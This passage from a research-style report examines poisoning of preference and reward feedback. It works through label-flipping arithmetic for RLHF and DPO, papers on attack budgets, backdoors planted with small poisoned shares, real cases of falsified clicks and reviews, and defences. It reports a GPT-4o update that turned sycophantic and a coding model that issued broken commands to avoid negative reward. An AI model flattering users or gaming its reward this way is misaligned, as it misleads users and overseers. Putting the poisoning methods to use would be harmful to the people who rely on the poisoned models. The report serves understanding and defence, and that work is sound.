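where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 prefer A. The fitted difference in scores is log(80/20), or 1.39. If an attacker flips 10 of those 80 labels, the difference falls to 0.85. After 31 flips it is −0.04, and the reward model prefers B.

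The effect on the language model depends on how closely the training keeps it to a reference model, usually the model as it was before. A parameter β sets the strength of this restraint, and the trained model chooses each answer with probability proportional to

(reference probability) · exp(r/β).

If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.5, the language model chooses A 94% of the time with the genuine labels, 84% after 10 labels are flipped and 48% after 31. If it were not held close to the reference model, it would choose A every time until the 31st flip and B every time from then on.

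Real datasets rarely contain 100 comparisons of the same two answers, and the reward model generalises across prompts. False labels on one subject can therefore change its scores on others, much as a false reward for one arm can change the estimates for another when the arms share features.

### How many false comparisons an attack needs

Two recent papers work out how many false comparisons an attack needs in simplified models where scores or preferences are linear in known features. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the whole environment and adds made-up comparisons to a genuine dataset so that the trained model ends up close to a target policy. The analysis covers RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from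 the comparisons.

For RLHF the count comes from a balance of forces. At the scores that would make the target policy best, the genuine comparisons pull the reward model back towards the truth, and the added ones have to cancel this pull. If the target scores put the preferred answer of an added comparison ahead by x, its pull is

x / (1 + e^x).

The pull of each added comparison is small when x is small, because the comparison provides little information about the target. It is also small when x is large, because the reward model already predicts the comparison's outcome and changes little when trained on it. The pull peaks at 0.278, when x = 1.28. If the genuine comparisons pull the other way with a total strength of 1,000 on this scale, the attacker's construction uses about 3,600 added comparisons. Doubling the genuine data, with more of the same kind, doubles both the opposing pull and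 the number of added comparisons.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO resists better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. The conclusion rests on a lower bound for DPO, which is roughly

(λ / 0.278) · (distance between target and reference)² − n,

where λ is the strength of the restraint in DPO training and n is the number of genuine comparisons. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the bound is 360 − n, so it is empty once the dataset has more than 360 genuine comparisons. For a dataset of 20,000, the distance would have to exceed about 75. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be empty and argue that real targets usually lie far from the reference. The conclusion is more secure for an attacker who writes the entire dataset.

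The other practical obstacle is that the construction uses many identical comparisons, which a search for duplicates would reveal. It also assumes that the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker who cannot add comparisons and can only flip existing labels. They start from how one flip changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model. The genuine label pushes the model towards one answer with a strength between 0 and 1, depending on how far the model already agrees. The flipped label pushes it the other way, and the two strengths always add up to 1. In linear DPO, a flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same fixed amount wherever the model currently is:

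β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer).

The attacker must then choose a set of flips whose shifts add up to the required total. If feature vectors have length at most 1, each shift has length at most 2β, so overcoming a genuine pull of strength G takes at least G/(2β) flips. With β = 1 and G = 40, that is 20 flips.

Flips can also fail when the shifts they cause point in different directions. Suppose that each shift has length 1 and that any two overlap by at most 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. Ten flips can then produce a combined shift of at most about 5.3, instead of 10, so they cannot overcome a pull stronger than that. Some targets cannot be reached with any set of flips, because the attacker can use each label only once, and deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-hard.

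Yang and colleagues took comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and turned each answer into features with DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. On these features they trained a linear DPO model, which ranks answers but does not write any. In the main test they used 50 comparisons, chose seven labels (14%) at random, and defined the target as the model that would result from flipping those seven. Two search methods found the same seven labels. After retraining, the policy's distance was 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target.

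The test starts from a set of flips that reaches the target, so the target is guaranteed to be reachable. An attacker that chose its own target would have no such guarantee. The experiments do test the theory of the search. One method found the planted flips in almost every run until a tuning parameter passed the value that the theorem predicts, and then failed quickly. The other did better on 401 comparisons chosen for low overlap than on a random set of the same size. But the trained policies hardly changed when the search picked some wrong labels, so finding the exact flips seems to matter less than the theory suggests, at least with so few comparisons.

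### Measurements on full language models

In experiments on language models, most of them from 2024, attacks succeeded with much smaller shares of false data. *SAFER* (2025), which looks for safety-related features inside reward models, summarises two of these experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons used to train a model with DPO, planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Junlin Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and standard defences did not stop the attack. In a dataset of 20,000, these shares are 100 and 60 comparisons.

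*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another experiment, the RankPoison attack, in which a dishonest rater flips labels so that the model learns to write longer answers, a goal that is easy to measure. The answers became noticeably longer, while the model's alignment on other prompts changed little. The paper also reports that in PoisonBench, a set of tests across many models, the effect of the poison was log-linear in its share of the data. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% does as much as going from 1% to 10%, and the first few false comparisons account for most of the danger.

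A small share of false comparisons is enough to install a backdoor, even though making a model adopt a chosen behaviour is the harder of the attacker's two goals. The linear models offer a likely explanation. The number of false comparisons needed depends on how strongly the genuine ones counteract them, and ordinary comparisons contain no trigger, so they have very little effect on how the model answers prompts that do. To change how the model answers everyone, the attacker would have to work against the whole dataset. None of these experiments measured how strongly the genuine data counteracts the attack, so the explanation remains untested on full models.

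*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Rando and Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training on any request. It also reports that larger models were not inherently more resistant and often generalised the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

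## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers ran these experiments on models they had trained themselves. Confirming a case of reward poisoning outside the laboratory would require evidence that someone deliberately falsified feedback, that a live system learned from that feedback as a reward, and that its choices changed as a result. No public case appears to meet all three conditions.

This does not show that such attacks never happen. A successful attack gives the target the best average in the company's log, just as real customer preference would. A company that finds false records also has reasons to keep quiet. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, a help page for advertisers, the company will not confirm whether it judged a particular click valid, even after an investigation, because the answer could help fraudsters avoid its filters. Companies also seldom publish the algorithm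 behind a ranking, so an outsider who discovers false feedback usually cannot tell whether a bandit learned from it.

### Fake views of a rival's advertisement

The incident most like the attacks in the theory dates from 2005, when Google ranked search advertisements partly by click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click. Anyone could lower the rate of every advertisement shown for a phrase by searching for it many times without clicking. ClickZ's *Impression Spam Worries Google Advertisers* describes an industry suspicion that some advertisers switched off their own ads, ran many searches, and switched the ads back on once their rivals had dropped. If the rival ads are treated as bandit arms, each of these searches gives them a fake reward of 0.

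One advertiser, Richard Leino, saw more than 100,000 displays in 12 hours for a phrase that usually had 8,000 a day. If 5% of the usual 8,000 displays led to a click, adding 100,000 displays without clicks would cut that day's click-through rate to below 0.4%. Leino estimated the damage at $1,000 to $2,000 over ten months, or 5% to 10% of revenue. Google later erased the false displays, which improved the rate, but the bursts kept coming back.

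This is one advertiser's account, and nobody identified who ran the searches. Google called the overall effect minimal, and Search Engine Watch's *Impression Spam A Problem For Google Ads?* noted that marketers had rarely raised the problem. It is also unclear whether Google's ranking learned as a bandit does, since the same attack would have worked just as well on a fixed formula that used the click-through rate. Google could disable an ad whose rate fell too low, and a disabled ad collects no genuine clicks that would restore its average. UCB abandons an arm in much the same way after an attacker has lowered its rewards. Google's help page still lists fake ad impressions meant to lower an advertiser's click-through rate as a kind of invalid traffic.

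Ordinary click fraud is much more common but less like reward poisoning. Competitors click on an ad to use up the advertiser's budget, and website owners pay people to click on ads that earn the owners money. These clicks are false rewards for any system that learns from clicks, but the fraudsters want the money and don't need to change what the system learns. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 550 million clicks on ecommerce ads in the last quarter of 2025. Google's network of partner websites and apps had the highest share of invalid clicks, while the sites that carry its search ads had the highest share of fraudulent ones. Both shares count only clicks that Google caught, so they don't measure how many others entered a learner's data.

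### Paid five-star reviews

The best measurements of falsified feedback come from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021). Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups with some 16,000 members each, although the same people often belonged to several groups. Sellers posted an average of 568 requests per group per day. A recruited reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

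The researchers tracked about 1,500 of these products and compared them with 2,714 competing products they had never seen in the groups. In the first two weeks after a seller began recruiting, a product received about 56% more reviews per week than otherwise expected, and its weekly average rating was 0.11 stars higher. Its position in Amazon's search results improved by about a third, enough to move a product from 150th place to about 100th.

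Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews. To isolate it, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period did not get the usual boost in positive reviews but were otherwise similar to products that did. Comparing the two groups showed that manipulating ratings significantly increased sales.

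The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks, and sales fell once the recruiting stopped. The better search position had barely slipped two months later. Amazon deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, on average more than 100 days after they appeared.

The study therefore shows that people falsified feedback and that sales changed, but not that a learner was involved. Amazon doesn't publish how its search ranking works, and much of the increase in sales could have come from shoppers who trusted the ratings rather than from a misled algorithm. To avoid detection, sellers also told reviewers to search for certain keywords and find the product in the results, so Amazon recorded a false search and a real but insincere purchase as well as the false rating. The study cannot separate the effects of these signals on the product's search position.

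Sellers in this market praise their own products, whereas most attacks studied in theory make rivals look worse. Zeng and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason for their 2026 analysis of records planted before deployment. Praise helps the target against every competitor at once, not just the one a bad review would hurt. The way the ratings fade also fits Zeng and colleagues' model, in which genuine feedback dilutes planted praise.

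### Spam reports and a chatbot

The clearest confirmed attempts to mislead a live learning system targeted Gmail's spam filter. In the blog post *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter has learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, though Bursztein doesn't say that any of them succeeded. The filter does learn from users, but it is a classifier, so it learns from labelled examples rather than by trying actions to see which earns the most.

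The same post describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the app stores. As with Amazon, the feedback was false, but there is no public evidence that the ranking came from a bandit.

Attack papers more often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after it posted racist and abusive messages. Zhang and colleagues call it a real-world example of an adversary manipulating user feedback to influence a reinforcement learner. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated attack by users who set out to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

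Neither statement mentions rewards. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says it's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which doesn't teach a chatbot anything. Tay generated other messages itself, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. If Tay did learn from its conversations, the attackers may have poisoned its training text, which is a different attack from falsifying rewards. The Tay incident shows that strangers will organise quickly to corrupt a public system, but it is poor evidence for any of the theorems.

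### Feedback that moved a model without an attacker

Two companies have described how user feedback changed a deployed language model in ways they did not want. In both cases the model learned from rewards, but nobody was attacking it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

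The account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The model also learned from the ratings during a round of training before release, rather than adjusting after every answer.

The failure of the release checks matters more for defence. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI judged the model in the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train it, so the trial could not reveal that the ratings were a poor guide. It would also have missed an attacker who biased the ratings in both training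 and the trial.

The second company makes the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its Composer model on the reactions of live users, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up. The company can release a new version every five hours. At first it discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a broken request to read a file. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Another flaw in the reward led the model to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

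These cases show that a consistent distortion in live feedback can change a deployed model, an effect any attack would rely on. But the distortions affected the feedback from every user, whereas an attacker with fake accounts controls only a small share of it. Neither case shows how large that share would have to be to change the model.

### The argument over realism

Critics of the theory can point out that the attacks needing the least tampering require abilities outsiders lack, such as seeing every choice and replacing a reward with any number. An outsider also rarely knows how often a system has tried each option, which makes even fake records that pass as valid hard to time.

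Batch updates are a further obstacle to attacks that read a learner's value table after every step, because there is nothing new to respond to between updates if the model changes only every five hours. Jackson and colleagues combine billions of tokens of interactions for each update, and say the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress at all. A few fake users would probably have no noticeable effect amid that noise.

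Zeng and colleagues reply that an outsider with fake accounts doesn't need to break into anything. Bursztein reports that black-market forums routinely sell accounts and IP addresses, and that this trade grew because websites limit how much each account can do. On Amazon, sellers recruit real people who have reviewed products before, and typically ask them to wait ten days after the purchase before posting a review.

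Large batches protect popular items better than obscure ones. In He and colleagues' data, sales rose much more for products that had been on sale for less than four months and had at most eight reviews. A bandit with thousands of arms has similarly little data on many of them, and a few dozen false records could outweigh everything it has learned about one of those arms.

The theorems also require the attacker to keep the learner on the target for nearly the whole horizon, which is a harder goal than many real manipulators have. The average recruiting campaign on Facebook lasted 23 days, and a seller may be satisfied with a month of extra sales. A proof that no attack using a small amount of corruption can hold a learner on its target indefinitely does not rule out an attack that takes customers from a competing shop for a month.

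Costs also vary widely between systems. A fake search costs almost nothing, while a paid review costs the seller the product and sometimes a commission. Attacking a log before launch can require planting tens of thousands of records, which might be affordable with clicks but far too expensive with reviews.

### How companies protect feedback

Published descriptions of defences focus on the data and the finished model. Google uses more than 200 filters on advertising traffic and its staff review suspicious cases, though recognising a pattern can take several weeks. Independent reviews are rare. In 2006 Alexander Tuzhilin examined Google's system for a court case and was surprised to find that most of the filters were very simple. ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’* reports that he nevertheless judged that they worked reasonably well.

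Late detection lets a company refund money, but it may not undo what a learner has done in the meantime. Google credits advertisers for invalid clicks found after the billing period, but doesn't change the campaign's reported figures. It doesn't disclose whether its ranking models discard those clicks. A bandit that recalculated its averages from a cleaned log would correct its estimates, but it wouldn't regain the reward it lost by playing the wrong arm.

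Bursztein recommends limiting how much data any one user or IP address can contribute, comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed set of trusted examples before launch. Limiting contributions could provide an upper limit on the attacker's budget, which the bandit defences with the best guarantees need. If each account can add at most five records with rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 fake accounts can distort the rewards by at most 5,000. To calculate this limit, the company still has to guess how many fake accounts exist.

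A test on trusted examples can catch a broad decline in quality, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. It would also not detect that a site had come to favour one mediocre product among thousands. In these descriptions, no company mentions using a learner whose regret stays bounded when some rewards are false, though some may use one. The companies have also not published how much false feedback gets past their filters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attack budgets in the theorems are larger or smaller than what a determined fraudster could achieve.
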